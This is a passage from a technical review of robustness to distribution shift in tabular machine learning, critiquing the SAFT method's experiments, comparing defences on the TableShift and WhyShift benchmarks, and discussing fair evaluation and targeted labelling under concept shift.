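After training, SAFT looks for an embedding with a high predicted score. It starts from the embeddings of the best feature sets found so far and repeatedly moves each one uphill:

E ← E + η ∂ω/∂E

Here E is the embedding, ω is the evaluator's prediction and η is the step size. The search can reach combinations that the agents never tried.

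The highest point may lie on a narrow peak, where a small displacement would lower the score a lot. Ying and colleagues expect the best embedding for the test data to differ from the best one for the training data, so they look for a broad peak instead. For example, suppose the score at distance d from the top is 0.80 − 10d² on a narrow peak and 0.78 − 0.5d² on a broad one. If a shift moves both peaks by 0.1, the score at the narrow peak's old position falls to 0.70, while the score at the broad peak's old position falls only to 0.775.

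SAFT searches for broad peaks by averaging. It divides the search into cycles, lowers the step size steadily during each cycle, and then resets it. After k cycles, the chosen embedding is

(E₀ + E₁ + … + Eₖ) / (k + 1)

where E₀ is the starting point and the others are the positions at the end of each cycle.

This adapts stochastic weight averaging, in which a neural network is trained on a different random batch of rows at each step. The random batches make the network's parameters wander around a good region, and their average lies near its centre. SAFT's search lacks this randomness because the evaluator stays fixed. With small steps, the embedding may simply climb the nearest peak, leaving the average partway up the slope. If the embedding starts at a distance of 1 from the top and halves that distance in each cycle, it is 0.125 away after three cycles, but the average of its four positions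 is 0.47 away. Averaging might still be useful, because the evaluator's predictions are probably more reliable near feature sets it has seen, but it does not favour a broad peak over a narrow one.

Flatness also protects only against small displacements. If a hospital's new testing policy makes the number of blood tests uninformative, all feature sets that rely on that number score lower, however broad their peak was.

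### Scaling the training and test data

Before applying the formulas, SAFT normalises the training and test data separately, so that each column in each set has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Separate scaling corrects a change of units but also erases a real change in the population. An illustration with Boston housing data confirms that the scaling is separate, because the training and test distributions of building age and house value line up closely after normalisation, which shared scaling could not achieve. House value is the outcome in this dataset, so the illustration uses test outcomes that a modeller would not have.

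The paper's conclusion nevertheless states that SAFT uses only training data and needs no knowledge of the test distribution. Scaling the features requires no test outcomes, but it does require enough test rows to estimate each column's mean and standard deviation. A lender who scores applications one at a time may not have enough rows.

Scaling before calculating a ratio can also make the ratio unstable. Suppose incomes have a mean of 40,000 and a standard deviation of 20,000, and a borrower earning 40,400 has debt one standard deviation above average. The scaled income is 0.02, so the ratio of scaled debt to scaled income is 50. If the estimated mean income were 40,800 instead, the scaled income would be −0.02 and the ratio −50.

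After applying the formulas, SAFT reverses the scaling, as RevIN does for forecasts. But a new column such as scaled debt divided by scaled income has no original mean or standard deviation to restore, and the paper does not explain which statistics to use.

### Scores on 16 datasets

Ying and colleagues compared SAFT with ten other feature transformation methods on 16 public datasets. They trained a random forest on each method's features. They scored classification with F1, which combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that the model finds. For regression, they used 1 − RAE, where RAE is the model's total absolute error divided by that of always predicting the average. A perfect model scores 1 on either measure.

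| Dataset | Rows | SAFT | Best rival score | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing Boston | 506 | 0.405 | 0.395 | NFS, MOAT, ELLM-FT |
| Airfoil | 1,503 | 0.743 | 0.743 | ELLM-FT |
| openml_586 | 1,000 | 0.649 | 0.626 | NEAT |
| openml_589 | 1,000 | 0.582 | 0.509 | Random generation, ELLM-FT |
| openml_607 | 1,000 | 0.516 | 0.438 | ELLM-FT |
| openml_616 | 500 | 0.534 | 0.528 | NEAT, ELLM-FT |
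| openml_618 | 1,000 | 0.468 | 0.468 | ELLM-FT |
| openml_620 | 1,000 | 0.545 | 0.566 | MOAT |
| openml_637 | 500 | 0.424 | 0.400 | ELLM-FT |
| Higgs Boson | 50,000 | 0.704 | 0.704 | ELLM-FT |
| SpectF | 267 | 0.799 | 0.792 | ERG, ELLM-FT |
| UCI Credit | 30,000 | 0.816 | 0.809 | Random generation, NEAT |
| Wine Quality Red | 999 | 0.700 | 0.681 | MOAT |
| Wine Quality White | 4,900 | 0.734 | 0.730 | Random generation, MOAT, ELLM-FT |
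| Pima Indian | 768 | 0.780 | 0.763 | MOAT |
| German Credit | 1,000 | 0.743 | 0.723 | NEAT |

The first nine datasets are regression tasks. ELLM-FT uses a large language model to propose features, and ERG applies operations to every column and keeps the most useful results.

SAFT was ahead of the baselines on 12 datasets, tied with ELLM-FT on three and lost to MOAT on openml_620, although Ying and colleagues report that it consistently outperforms the baselines on all datasets. Its median lead over the best baseline was only about 0.01. Its lead of 0.007 on SpectF could easily be chance, because the test set has 53 rows and a single prediction changes accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. On the white wine data, random generation came within 0.004 of SAFT.

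On the red wine data, they also tried five other models in place of the random forest. SAFT's features gave the best scores with a support vector machine, a decision tree and ridge regression, and tied for the best with the lasso. With a nearest-neighbour model, SAFT scored 0.556, below random generation's 0.629. The random forest scores in this comparison don't all match the main results. MOAT's score is 0.588 here but 0.681 there, a much larger difference than SAFT's lead of 0.019.

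Ying and colleagues tested the three defences by removing each in turn on six datasets: SpectF, the two wine datasets, openml_616, openml_618 and openml_637. The scores fell every time, which suggests that each defence contributes to the final score, but not necessarily to robustness to shift.

### Were the datasets shifted?

Ying and colleagues used the first 80% of each dataset's rows for training and the last 20% for testing. They kept a dataset if a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test at the 5% level found a difference between the two parts in any column. Without a correction for multiple testing, a table with many columns will usually be kept even if nothing has shifted; with 25 independent columns, the chance is 72%. In the largest dataset, Higgs Boson, the test finds a difference if the cumulative distributions of a column's training and test values are only 1.5 percentage points apart at any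 value.

Row order can reflect time or place in real tables, so some of these shifts may be genuine. But at least two of the numbered datasets are simulated: openml_620, which is OpenML's *fri_c1_1000_25* (2014), and openml_618, which is OpenML's *fri_c3_1000_50* (2014). Both belong to a family of 80 artificial datasets in which the outcome is a fixed function of the first five columns plus noise, and the remaining columns have no effect.

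The other five numbered datasets probably belong to the same family. They have 500 or 1,000 rows, both standard sizes for the family, and OpenML lists other members, such as *fri_c4_500_25* (2014), under neighbouring numbers. If the generator drew each row independently, as is usual for simulated data, the first 800 rows and the last 200 come from the same distribution. Any shift the test detected would then be due to chance, and splitting by row order would be no different from splitting at random.

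Seven of the 16 datasets may therefore measure ordinary in-distribution performance, including openml_589 and openml_607, where SAFT had its largest leads. The gains could come from discarding useless columns. On openml_616, SAFT reduced 50 columns to seven, two of them new, and improved the model's performance by 29%. Ying and colleagues attribute this to features that withstand the shift, and note that the most informative columns differed between the training and test data. But with 100 test rows and about 45 irrelevant columns, the columns ranked most informative would differ by chance even without a shift.

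The same problem affects the experiment that removed SAFT's defences, because all three regression datasets in it are numbered ones. Every column of openml_618 already has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With 800 training rows and 200 test rows, a column's training and test means would typically differ by only about 0.08 standard deviations. Normalisation had almost nothing to correct in this dataset, so the lower score without it probably has another cause, such as random variation between searches.

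*Reinforcement-Enhanced Autoregressive Feature Transformation* reports a score of 0.692 for MOAT on openml_618 with a random split and a random forest, while Ying and colleagues report 0.427. If the rows are independent draws, distribution shift can't explain such a large gap, but different settings or a different way of calculating the score might. MOAT's original scores are also higher than SAFT's on six of the seven numbered datasets, though the two papers' scores may not be directly comparable.

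### Comparisons that would test robustness

The ten methods compared with SAFT are all general feature-transformation methods, and none is a defence against shift, such as importance weighting or CORAL. Giving MOAT the same separate scaling as SAFT would be especially informative, because it would show how much the weights and the flatness-aware search add. The main comparison also omits a random forest trained on the original columns, so it doesn't show whether transforming the features helped.

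The main comparison also lacks a control without a shift. Suppose SAFT scores 0.74 and a rival 0.70 on a random split, and 0.64 and 0.60 on a shifted one. SAFT has better features, but both methods lose 0.10, so SAFT is no more robust. If both scored 0.70 on the random split, SAFT's lead on the shifted split would be evidence of robustness. Ying and colleagues tested SAFT on five splits of the white wine data, each with a different fifth of the rows as test data, and found similar scores. This might mean that SAFT is robust, or that the splits differ little from each other.

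The study therefore supports a narrower claim than its title suggests. On these splits, a random forest with SAFT's features did at least as well as one with any competing method's features on 15 of 16 datasets. The study did not test whether SAFT reduces the loss of accuracy caused by a shift.

SAFT's improvement also takes a long time to compute. On openml_618, a table of 1,000 rows, collecting the feature sets took four hours and the rest of SAFT took another hour and a half. AutoFeat, which generates many features and keeps the informative ones, took three seconds and scored 0.436, compared with SAFT's 0.468. SAFT was faster than MOAT on all six datasets for which Ying and colleagues report times, but both need the slow collection stage.

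### CAFE, a later method based on causes

No independent replication of SAFT appears to have been published. The closest follow-up is *CAFE* (Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues, 2026), which comes partly from the same researchers. *CAFE* does not include a comparison with SAFT, but its tests included original columns and real shifts.

CAFE first estimates which columns cause the outcome directly, which cause it through other columns, and which do neither. Three agents then build new features and receive a larger reward for improvements that use likely causes. This reward can favour severity over the number of blood tests, even when the number of blood tests scores slightly higher in training. However, CAFE depends on a correct causal graph, and the method for estimating the graph assumes linear relations and no unrecorded common causes. The second assumption often fails in tabular data.

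Malarkkan and colleagues tested CAFE on US census data, training on California and testing separately on Texas and Ohio, then training on 2014 data and testing on 2018 data. CAFE kept between 91.4% and 95.2% of its in-distribution performance. GRFG, one of the methods SAFT was compared with, did worse than the original columns in two of the three shifts. A method can therefore beat other feature-transformation methods and still do worse than no transformation.

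Unlike SAFT, CAFE uses shared scaling when it selects a scaling operation, so any robustness it has does not come from making the test columns look like the training columns.

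## How the defences compare on benchmarks of real shifts

Many of the results so far come from papers that introduce a method and choose the datasets to test it on. A benchmark instead runs many methods on the same shifts and gives each the same amount of tuning. Two such benchmarks for tabular data, TableShift and WhyShift, appeared in 2023. In both, no defence reliably beat well-tuned boosted trees, but both left out several of the defences described above.

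### TableShift: 15 tasks and 19 methods

Gardner and colleagues built TableShift from public data on health, finance, education, public policy and voting. Every task is a yes-or-no prediction, and one variable, such as region or type of insurance, separates the training rows from the test rows. The table gives the shift gap of a tuned XGBoost or LightGBM model, whichever had the better validation accuracy:

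| Prediction | Variable that separates training and test rows | Shift gap, percentage points | Several training domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil's next answer is correct (ASSISTments) | School | −34.49 | Yes |
| Borrower repays a home equity credit line (HELOC) | Estimated risk level | −22.58 | No |
| Public health insurance | Disability status | −14.46 | No |
| College has a low completion rate | Type of institution | −11.16 | Yes |
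| Death in hospital after intensive care | Type of insurance | −6.30 | Yes |
| Sepsis within six hours | Length of stay | −6.05 | No |
| Return to hospital within 30 days | Source of admission | −5.94 | Yes |
| High blood lead in a child | Poverty level | −5.12 | No |
| Diabetes | Race | −4.48 | Yes |
| Hypertension | Body mass index | −4.36 | No |
| Long stay in intensive care | Type of insurance | −3.39 | Yes |
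| Voted in a presidential election | Region | −2.58 | Yes |
| Received food stamps | Region | −2.39 | Yes |
| Unemployment | Level of education | −1.28 | Yes |
| Income of at least $56,000 | Region | −1.25 | Yes |

The median gap is 5.1 points. The gap on the voting task has a standard error of 1.6 points, so it could be due to chance, although Gardner and colleagues meant to keep only tasks with a statistically significant gap.

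The 19 methods include four general-purpose models (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and a plain neural network) and five networks designed for tables. The other ten are defences. Three are versions of DRO, with chi-squared limits, CVaR limits or named groups, and one uses adversarial training to try to protect against changes in the outcome shares. The other six are domain generalisation methods, which ran only on the ten tasks with several training domains. Three of these, DANN, Deep CORAL and MMD, are the alignment methods described earlier. Invariant risk minimisation looks for an embedding for which the same final predictor is best in every domain, VREx penalises unequal losses across domains, and Domain MixUp trains on blends of rows.

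Each method had 100 tuning trials per task. The researchers kept the trial with the best accuracy on validation rows from the training distribution, and they used no test data during training.

No method consistently did better than the boosted trees. Some defences had smaller shift gaps, but mainly because they were less accurate in-distribution. An invented example shows why a smaller gap can be worthless:

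| Model | In-distribution accuracy | Out-of-distribution accuracy | Shift gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 84% | 76% | −8 |
| Neural network | 82% | 74% | −8 |
| Neural network with a defence | 78% | 74% | −4 |

The defence halves the gap between the error rates on the training and test distributions, but only because the network makes more errors on the training distribution. It makes as many errors on the test distribution as before. A smaller gap is therefore not enough to show that a defence works, since a model that guesses at random on both distributions has no gap.

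The DRO methods in TableShift train plain neural networks, as is usual in DRO research. Comparing them with XGBoost therefore tests the network and the defence together, and a good defence could lose because it is used with a weaker model. Gardner and colleagues also tried some combinations of robust losses with stronger networks and found the same overall pattern, but they describe these tests as exploratory.

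The gaps were larger where the outcome shares had changed more, with a correlation of 0.71. The four tasks with the largest change in shares (ASSISTments, HELOC, public health insurance and college completion) also had the four largest gaps. Part of this relationship may be arithmetic. Suppose that 80% of borrowers in the training data and 60% in the test data repay their loans. A model that predicts repayment for everyone has a gap of −20 points, even if the relationship between borrowers' features and repayment has not changed. The methods meant for changed outcome shares did not eliminate the gaps and often lowered both accuracies.

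Gardner and colleagues also suggest that covariate shift may explain more of the remaining loss than concept shift, but their evidence for this is weak. It is a correlation of 0.99 between changes in the features and changes in the models' predictions. A fixed model's predictions depend only on the features, so the predictions should change with them whether or not P(Y|X) has changed.

### WhyShift: shifts sorted by cause

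Liu, Wang and colleagues introduced WhyShift in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023). They picked seven settings from data on the US census, taxi trips and road accidents to cover a range of causes. They then used DISDE, the decomposition described earlier, to estimate how much of each accuracy loss came from concept shift. The table gives the accuracy lost by the best XGBoost model. The covariate-shift column is calculated from the two columns before it, and R² measures how well in-distribution accuracy predicts out-of-distribution accuracy across all the models tested.

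| Outcome and shift | Accuracy lost, points | Share from concept shift | Points from covariate shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 1.1 | 0.19 |
| Moved house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 1.5 | 0.37 |
| Long taxi ride, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0 | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 6.3 | 0.38 |
| Severe road accident, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 8.6 | 0.04 |
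| Public health insurance, New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 5.6 | 0.75 |
| Income in California, younger to older | 11.2 | 0% | 11.2 | 0.84 |

The last setting is artificial. The researchers resampled data on Californians so that 80% of the training rows came from one side of age 25 and 80% of the test rows from the other. They needed this setting because, among the natural shifts, covariate shift was prominent only in those over time.

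Across all the natural settings, Liu and colleagues examined pairs of training and test distributions between which accuracy fell by more than eight points. Concept shift caused over half the loss in 87.2% of these pairs and over 60% of it in 70.2%. Elsewhere they report that concept shift was the main cause in 80% of them. They also put the number of such pairs at 169, but the percentages probably refer to a smaller group, because 169 is the number of all possible pairs in the six natural settings and neither 87.2% nor 70.2% of it is close to a whole number. The later version of the paper, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, reached the same conclusion with eight datasets instead of five.

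These figures describe shifts between places and periods in a few datasets, and shifts between demographic groups can differ considerably. Liu and colleagues also measured the relative regret of XGBoost on five datasets that researchers often use to study such groups. In one, they trained on white men and tested on non-white women. The relative regret was small in all five, so a model trained on the test group would have done little better. In such a case, a defence can improve the model only slightly, even if accuracy is lower for the test group.

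### DRO, balancing and decorrelation in WhyShift

WhyShift compared 22 methods, with 200 hyperparameter configurations of each for every pair of distributions. Tree ensembles were competitive in six of the seven settings, but their accuracy fell about as much as other models' did. Their advantage on the test data may therefore come from a better fit to the training data, as in TableShift.

The five DRO methods, which again trained plain neural networks, did well on the taxi data, the moving-house task and the artificial age shift, but worse in the other four settings. Their results also depended heavily on the hyperparameters. Since DRO guards against an imagined worst case, a modeller without test data has little basis for deciding how bad that case should be.

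In the talk *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, Namkoong, one of WhyShift's creators, summarises a further analysis of 10,000 DRO models. The choice between trees, linear models and neural networks mattered much more than the set of distributions that DRO guarded against. In one experiment, the researchers trained boosted trees on the worst-case distribution that DRO had found. Accuracy improved in the worst of 50 states but fell a lot across the states, probably because the worst-case distribution did not resemble any real state. Limiting DRO to shifts in a few chosen columns did not solve the problem, because performance varied a lot with the choice of columns. The slides report these results only in outline.

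WhyShift tests six methods that use balancing or row weights, all with XGBoost as the underlying model. Four balance classes or groups by weighting or discarding rows. A fifth, JTT, trains a model twice and gives more weight the second time to rows that the first model got wrong. The sixth is DWR, the decorrelation method described earlier. Liu and colleagues report that these methods did not clearly improve on plain XGBoost, but they do not discuss DWR separately.

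This is a limited test of reweighting, because the groups were men and women in the census data and hours of the day in the traffic data. Giving men and women equal weight does not correct for other differences between the populations of Nebraska and Louisiana. The test is also hard for DWR, because decorrelation mainly helps models that cannot represent the true relation, and boosted trees are flexible. The result gives little reason to add DWR to XGBoost, but DWR might still help a linear model on the same shifts.

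### Whether in-distribution accuracy predicts out-of-distribution accuracy

Gardner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 (an R² of about 0.66) between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy and concluded that improving the first will probably improve the second. Liu and colleagues found that this relationship breaks down under strong concept shift. In WhyShift, R² was above 0.66 in the two settings dominated by covariate shift and below it in the other five. On road accidents, in-distribution accuracy explained only 4% of the variation in out-of-distribution accuracy.

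The disagreement arises partly because the correlation of 0.81 pools 15 tasks, while WhyShift's R² compares models on a single shift. The pooled correlation therefore partly reflects differences in difficulty between tasks. Suppose three models are 90%, 91% and 92% accurate in-distribution on an easy task, and 88%, 87% and 86% accurate out-of-distribution. On a hard task, each accuracy is 20 points lower. The correlation over the six results is 0.99, although on both tasks the most accurate model in-distribution is the least accurate after the shift.

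Gardner and colleagues also report that in-distribution accuracy and the change in outcome shares together explain over 99% of the variation in out-of-distribution accuracy. The change in outcome shares has one value per task, so it helps explain why some tasks have larger losses than others, but a modeller can't use it to choose between two models for the same task.

The kind of shift matters too. Under covariate shift with good overlap, a model closer to the true P(Y|X) has an advantage in both distributions, but under concept shift, a closer fit to the old relation can make predictions worse. For example, the model that made the best use of the number of blood tests can lose the most accuracy when the hospital changes its testing policy. The results in WhyShift fit this pattern only loosely, since the taxi data have a higher R² than the accident data, even though DISDE attributes all of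 the loss on taxi rides to concept shift and only 60% of the loss on accidents.

Third, TableShift compares the best trial of each method, while WhyShift calculates R² across every configuration, about 4,400 models per setting. Some of the scatter in WhyShift's results may come from DRO and balancing configurations that a modeller would never deploy.

In-distribution accuracy is a reasonable way to discard poor models but is less reliable for choosing between good ones, especially if the relation between features and outcome may have changed.

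### Defences that the benchmarks leave untested

The two benchmarks cover only some of the defences:

| Defence | TableShift | WhyShift |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting by the density ratio | Not tested | Not tested |
| DRO | Tested with plain neural networks | Tested with plain neural networks |
| Balancing classes or groups | Not tested with fixed weights | Tested with XGBoost |
| Decorrelation | Not tested | DWR, with XGBoost |
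| Alignment between training domains | DANN, Deep CORAL and MMD | Not tested |
| Alignment with test rows, including separate scaling | Not tested | Not tested |

TableShift gives methods no information about the test distribution, so it cannot evaluate importance weighting or separate scaling. Its results for DANN, Deep CORAL and MMD do not show how well methods that use test data would work, because training a network to represent nine hospitals similarly is a different task from matching them to a tenth hospital using its unlabelled rows.

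WhyShift's decomposition indicates where density-ratio weighting would have something to correct. Concept shift caused most of the loss on road accidents, but covariate shift still accounted for 8.6 points, more than in the insurance data for 2010 to 2017, where it was the main cause. Weighting might recover only part of this loss, since it cannot help with rows that are harder to predict or missing from the training data. It would have almost nothing to correct on the taxi data. The closest evidence is still the experiment by Amoukou and colleagues, in which weighting added little to XGBoost's improvement.

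For TableShift, Gardner and colleagues kept only tasks on which strong tuned baselines had a shift gap, so the median gap of 5.1 points is a poor estimate of how much accuracy models lose on a typical table. The selection also leaves out tables where ordinary training holds up well and a defence might do harm. If anything, choosing tasks on which ordinary models do badly should favour the defences, which makes the defences' failure to beat boosted trees more convincing.

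### Splits by date

Many deployed models are used on the same kind of customers or patients as before, but at a later date. TabReD, the benchmark by Rubachev and colleagues that Cai and Ye used in the experiments described earlier, reproduces this situation by training models on older rows and testing them on newer ones. According to Cai and Ye, Rubachev and colleagues argue that all tabular data are inherently temporal. They recommend splitting by date especially in industrial applications, where tables tend to have many features and visible time stamps. TableShift instead focuses on shifts from one domain to another.

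A split by date can mix several kinds of shift. In the insurance data from New York, most of the loss came from covariate shift, but changes in prices, laws and habits can also change P(Y|X). The split also affects how similar the newest training rows are to the test rows, which mattered in Cai and Ye's experiments. A new defence that trains on recent rows can therefore beat a baseline that reserves those rows for validation, even if the defence itself does not improve performance.

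*Beyond IID* (2026) includes temporal data in a much larger benchmark, BeyondArena, which contains 142 datasets selected from 1,128. Each dataset is split at random, by date, or by group, with whole groups such as hospitals kept out of training. The paper compares 11 models: a linear model, five tree ensembles, two neural networks and three tabular foundation models.

The foundation models did worse than tuned trees and networks on temporal data, but they did badly on large tables in general, and 57% of the temporal datasets had more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the others. After the researchers controlled for size and other properties, temporal structure no longer had a significant effect on the foundation models' rank, but splits by group still did.

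### Tabular foundation models under shift

Pretraining on many artificial or real tables could make a tabular foundation model more robust, but the training rows it uses as context can still be unrepresentative of the test rows.

XGBoost was more accurate than TabPFN v2 in *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments*. A later paper, *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (July 2026), tests nine models, including TabPFN versions 2 to 3, two versions of TabICL, Mitra and LimiX. It uses three TableShift tasks and measures AUC instead of accuracy. The drops in AUC ranged from 0.003 to 0.060.

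The losses were largest for childhood lead, intermediate for HELOC and smallest for voting. In TableShift, by contrast, boosted trees lost 22.6 percentage points of accuracy on HELOC and only 5.1 on childhood lead. The models differ, but the choice of measure may explain much of the reversal. Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 90% of the borrowers who repay and 60% of those who default. If 80% of borrowers repay in training and 30% in the test data, its accuracy falls from 84% to 69%. Its AUC stays the same if each class keeps the same feature distribution, because AUC compares a random member of one class with a random member of the other. HELOC is not a pure label shift, though, because Gardner and colleagues split it by estimated credit risk, which also changes the features.

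The July 2026 study found that in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance rise together, but the evidence for this is weaker among models of similar quality. On HELOC, the in-distribution AUCs ranged only from 0.70 to 0.74, and the two versions of TabICL had the best out-of-distribution scores despite middling in-distribution ones. The study also found no robustness advantage from pretraining on real tables. This comparison is hard to interpret because the study groups Google's TabFM with the models pretrained on real data but describes TabFM's training data as synthetic. The study has no results for boosted trees on the same splits, so it cannot show whether foundation models are more or less robust than XGBoost.

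*Beyond IID* compares foundation models with trees and neural networks. On about 70% of the 142 datasets, at least one foundation model matched or beat every other kind of model, although the researchers had tuned only the other models. On data split by group, the tuned trees and networks did better than the foundation models. Several of the researchers helped to develop the foundation models TabPFN or TabICL, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate this weakness.

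The result for grouped data may partly reflect how the researchers prepared the columns. They removed the column that identified the group, or replaced it with summary features if all rows in a group shared one outcome. This preparation helped most models, but TabPFN-2.6 did substantially better without it. The benchmark also assigns groups to training and test sets by cross-validation, so a held-out hospital is new to the model but comes from the same pool as the others. This is an easier case than a deliberate shift from richer to poorer households.

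*When to Trust a PFN* tested TabPFN v2.5 and TabICL v2 on 14 datasets with shifts and describes the effect on accuracy as ranging from benign to catastrophic. Seven of the datasets are ordinary tables, and the other seven contain embeddings that another network computed from images or texts. An average over such a mixed collection would be a poor guide to performance on a particular table, so a modeller who wants to use a foundation model still has to test it on a shift like the one they expect.

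### How to test a defence fairly

The test split should imitate the deployment. *Beyond IID* gives the example of two people who use the same table of transactions. One looks for fraud among past transactions and can use a random split, because the rows to be checked come from the same period as the training rows. The other wants to stop fraud as it happens and needs a split by date. Similarly, a model meant for new hospitals needs to be tested on hospitals that contributed no training rows. On two grouped datasets in the paper, using random splits reversed the order of between a fifth and a quarter of all pairs of models.

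One train-test split is rarely enough to compare the methods. Liu and colleagues found that the ranking of methods changed between target states even when the training state and the task stayed the same. Testing on ten thousand patients from one new hospital gives a precise estimate of performance there but little information about performance at the next one. With data from several hospitals, the modeller can hold out each in turn. With dated rows, the modeller can move the cut-off date back several times, each time training only on the rows before it. Every method should get the same training rows in each split.

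The baselines should include tuned boosted trees and the same model without the defence. If the defence is DRO on a neural network, the comparison with an ordinary network shows what DRO adds, and the comparison with the trees shows whether the result is worth using. All methods need the same number of tuning trials, because a defence with 200 trials has more chances to find a good configuration than a baseline run once with default settings. For importance weighting, shuffling the weights among the training rows is a useful extra control, because it keeps the effective sample size the same but removes the information about the test distribution.

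The choice of validation rows can matter as much as the choice of method. In one WhyShift setting, Liu and colleagues substantially improved both DRO and the tree ensembles by selecting hyperparameters on labelled rows from the test distribution instead of the training distribution. If a defence can be tuned on such rows, the baselines must have access to them too, and the final score must be calculated on other rows. If no test labels will be available in deployment, the validation rows have to come from the training data. Holding out whole groups or later dates is usually better than selecting rows at random. In BeyondArena, holding out data this way improved the models' test performance on average but hardly changed their ranking.

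When a defence uses unlabelled test rows, the comparison should make this clear and include the number of rows used. Separate scaling, for example, should be compared with shared scaling on the same model.

The results should give in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy side by side, with an estimate of uncertainty. A defence can shrink the shift gap just by making the model worse on familiar rows, so the gap alone is misleading. Testing on a random split of the same table also helps, because it shows whether a method improves accuracy even without a shift.

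Finally, the report should give the share of each outcome in both datasets and the accuracy within each class. The modeller can then work out how accurate each model would be if only the outcome shares had changed. The table extends the invented loan example, in which the share of borrowers who repay falls from 80% to 30%:

| Model | Right about those who repay | Right about those who default | In-distribution accuracy | Expected accuracy with the new shares | Measured out-of-distribution accuracy |
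|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 90% | 60% | 84.0% | 69.0% | 65.0% |
| Neural network | 88% | 62% | 82.8% | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Neural network with a defence | 82% | 70% | 79.6% | 73.6% | 69.0% |

The defence raises the network's out-of-distribution accuracy by four points, but the change in outcome shares alone would give the defended network a 3.8-point lead, because it predicts default more readily. Both networks lose almost five more points for other reasons, so the defence has done little about the rest of the shift. An ordinary network with a lower threshold for predicting default might do just as well, so the comparison should include one.

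## Using test-period data: new labels, new features and adaptation

Reweighting, decorrelation and normalisation all reuse the outcomes in the training data. If the relation between features and outcome has changed, those outcomes reflect the old relation, and the modeller needs new information, such as labels from the test population or a feature that accounts for the change. Unlabelled test rows are easier to get, but they can only help with changes in the distribution of the features.

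### Finding where the relation has changed

Liu and colleagues worked through one case in detail. They trained XGBoost on 20,000 Californians to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Its accuracy was 10.3 points lower in Puerto Rico, mostly because of concept shift. To find out which people the change affected, they used an algorithm with four steps:

1. Train a domain classifier and use it to weight both samples towards the people they have in common, as DISDE does.
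2. Fit one model, f_P, to the weighted Californian rows and another, f_Q, to the weighted Puerto Rican rows.
3. Fit a shallow decision tree that predicts the gap |f_P(x) − f_Q(x)| from the features.
4. Return the leaves in which the predicted gap is at least b, a threshold that the modeller chooses.

The tree makes the result readable. For XGBoost, it picked out college-educated women aged 31 or over who worked about 35 to 49 hours a week in fields such as management, finance, law and education. With neural networks as the two models, it picked out a similar group of college-educated women, aged 39 or over and working more than 35 hours a week.

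The algorithm needs enough labelled test rows to fit f_Q, and a noisy f_Q can produce gaps where nothing has changed. Suppose both models' estimates have a standard error of 10 percentage points. The average absolute gap is then about 11 points even if the true relation is the same in both places, because positive and negative errors don't cancel when absolute values are averaged.

### A column that explains the change

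The jobs in this group usually require good communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak mainly Spanish. Liu and colleagues therefore suspected that the model lacked a column for English proficiency. The Census Bureau had recorded it, but the benchmark dataset left it out. Adding it almost closed the gap:

| Features | Accuracy in California | Accuracy in Puerto Rico | Drop, points |
|---|---|---|---|
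| Original columns | 81.7% | 71.4% | 10.3 |
| With English proficiency | 81.8% | 79.7% | 2.1 |

A column can be nearly useless in training and still matter a lot after a shift. In an invented example, a model that predicts whether graduates have a high income is trained in California and tested in Puerto Rico. In both places, 70% of graduates who speak English well have a high income, compared with 30% of other graduates. The share who speak English well is 90% in California and 20% in Puerto Rico. Without a column for English, the model predicts a high income for every graduate and is right for 66% of them in California and 38% in Puerto Rico. With the column, it predicts a high income only for those who speak English well and is right for 70% of graduates in both places. The column adds 32 percentage points in Puerto Rico but only 4 in California, so a modeller who chose columns by their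 in-distribution accuracy might have dropped it.

The improvement does not prove that language skills cause the difference in incomes, because wages in Puerto Rico might be lower for other reasons. A model that has learned to predict lower incomes for Californians with poor English would predict lower incomes for most Puerto Ricans, and would often be right. Checking the model's accuracy on Puerto Ricans who speak English well would help separate the two explanations, because the model would overestimate their incomes if wages were lower for everyone.

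The same column brought no significant improvement in South Dakota, where accuracy fell by 9.9 points and concept shift caused 65% of the drop. Most people there speak English, so the column probably captures little of the difference between South Dakota and California. A modeller therefore has to look for the missing column again at each new site. Liu and colleagues describe the case study as a heuristic illustration, not a rigorous analysis.

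### Labelling rows where they matter

The algorithm can also show where to collect labels. Liu and colleagues added 250 labelled Puerto Rican rows to the Californian training data, drawn either at random or only from the group the tree had found. They tried this with logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest, LightGBM and XGBoost. The targeted rows raised accuracy in Puerto Rico more than the random ones.

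Suppose the group makes up 5% of people in both places. The training data then contain 1,000 Californians from the group. A random sample of 250 Puerto Ricans adds only about 12 more people from the group, while the targeted sample adds 250. However, this comparison leaves out the labels needed to find the group. Liu and colleagues had 4,000 post-deployment rows, and a modeller who can label only 250 would have to use some of those labels to find the group.

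Even 250 targeted rows may not be enough to change the predictions. If 70% of the Californians in the group have a high income but only 30% of the Puerto Ricans do, the pooled share is 62%, so a model with no information about location still predicts a high income for everyone in the group. The new rows would each need more than four times the weight of an old row to change that prediction. Alternatively, adding a column for location lets a tree split on it and learn the 30% share for Puerto Ricans directly.

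Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, use a classical bound to describe this trade-off. Let β be the share of the labelled rows that come from the test population, and α the share of the training loss that the modeller assigns to them. Compared with equal weights, the bound multiplies the part of the error due to limited data by

√(α²/β + (1 − α)²/(1 − β))

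and the part due to the shift by about 1 − α. The table gives both for 20,000 old rows:

| Loss assigned to new rows | Shift part that remains | Data part, 32 new rows | Data part, 2,000 new rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | × 2.7 | × 1.0 |
| 50% | 50% | × 12.5 | × 1.7 |
| 100% | 0% | × 25 | × 3.3 |

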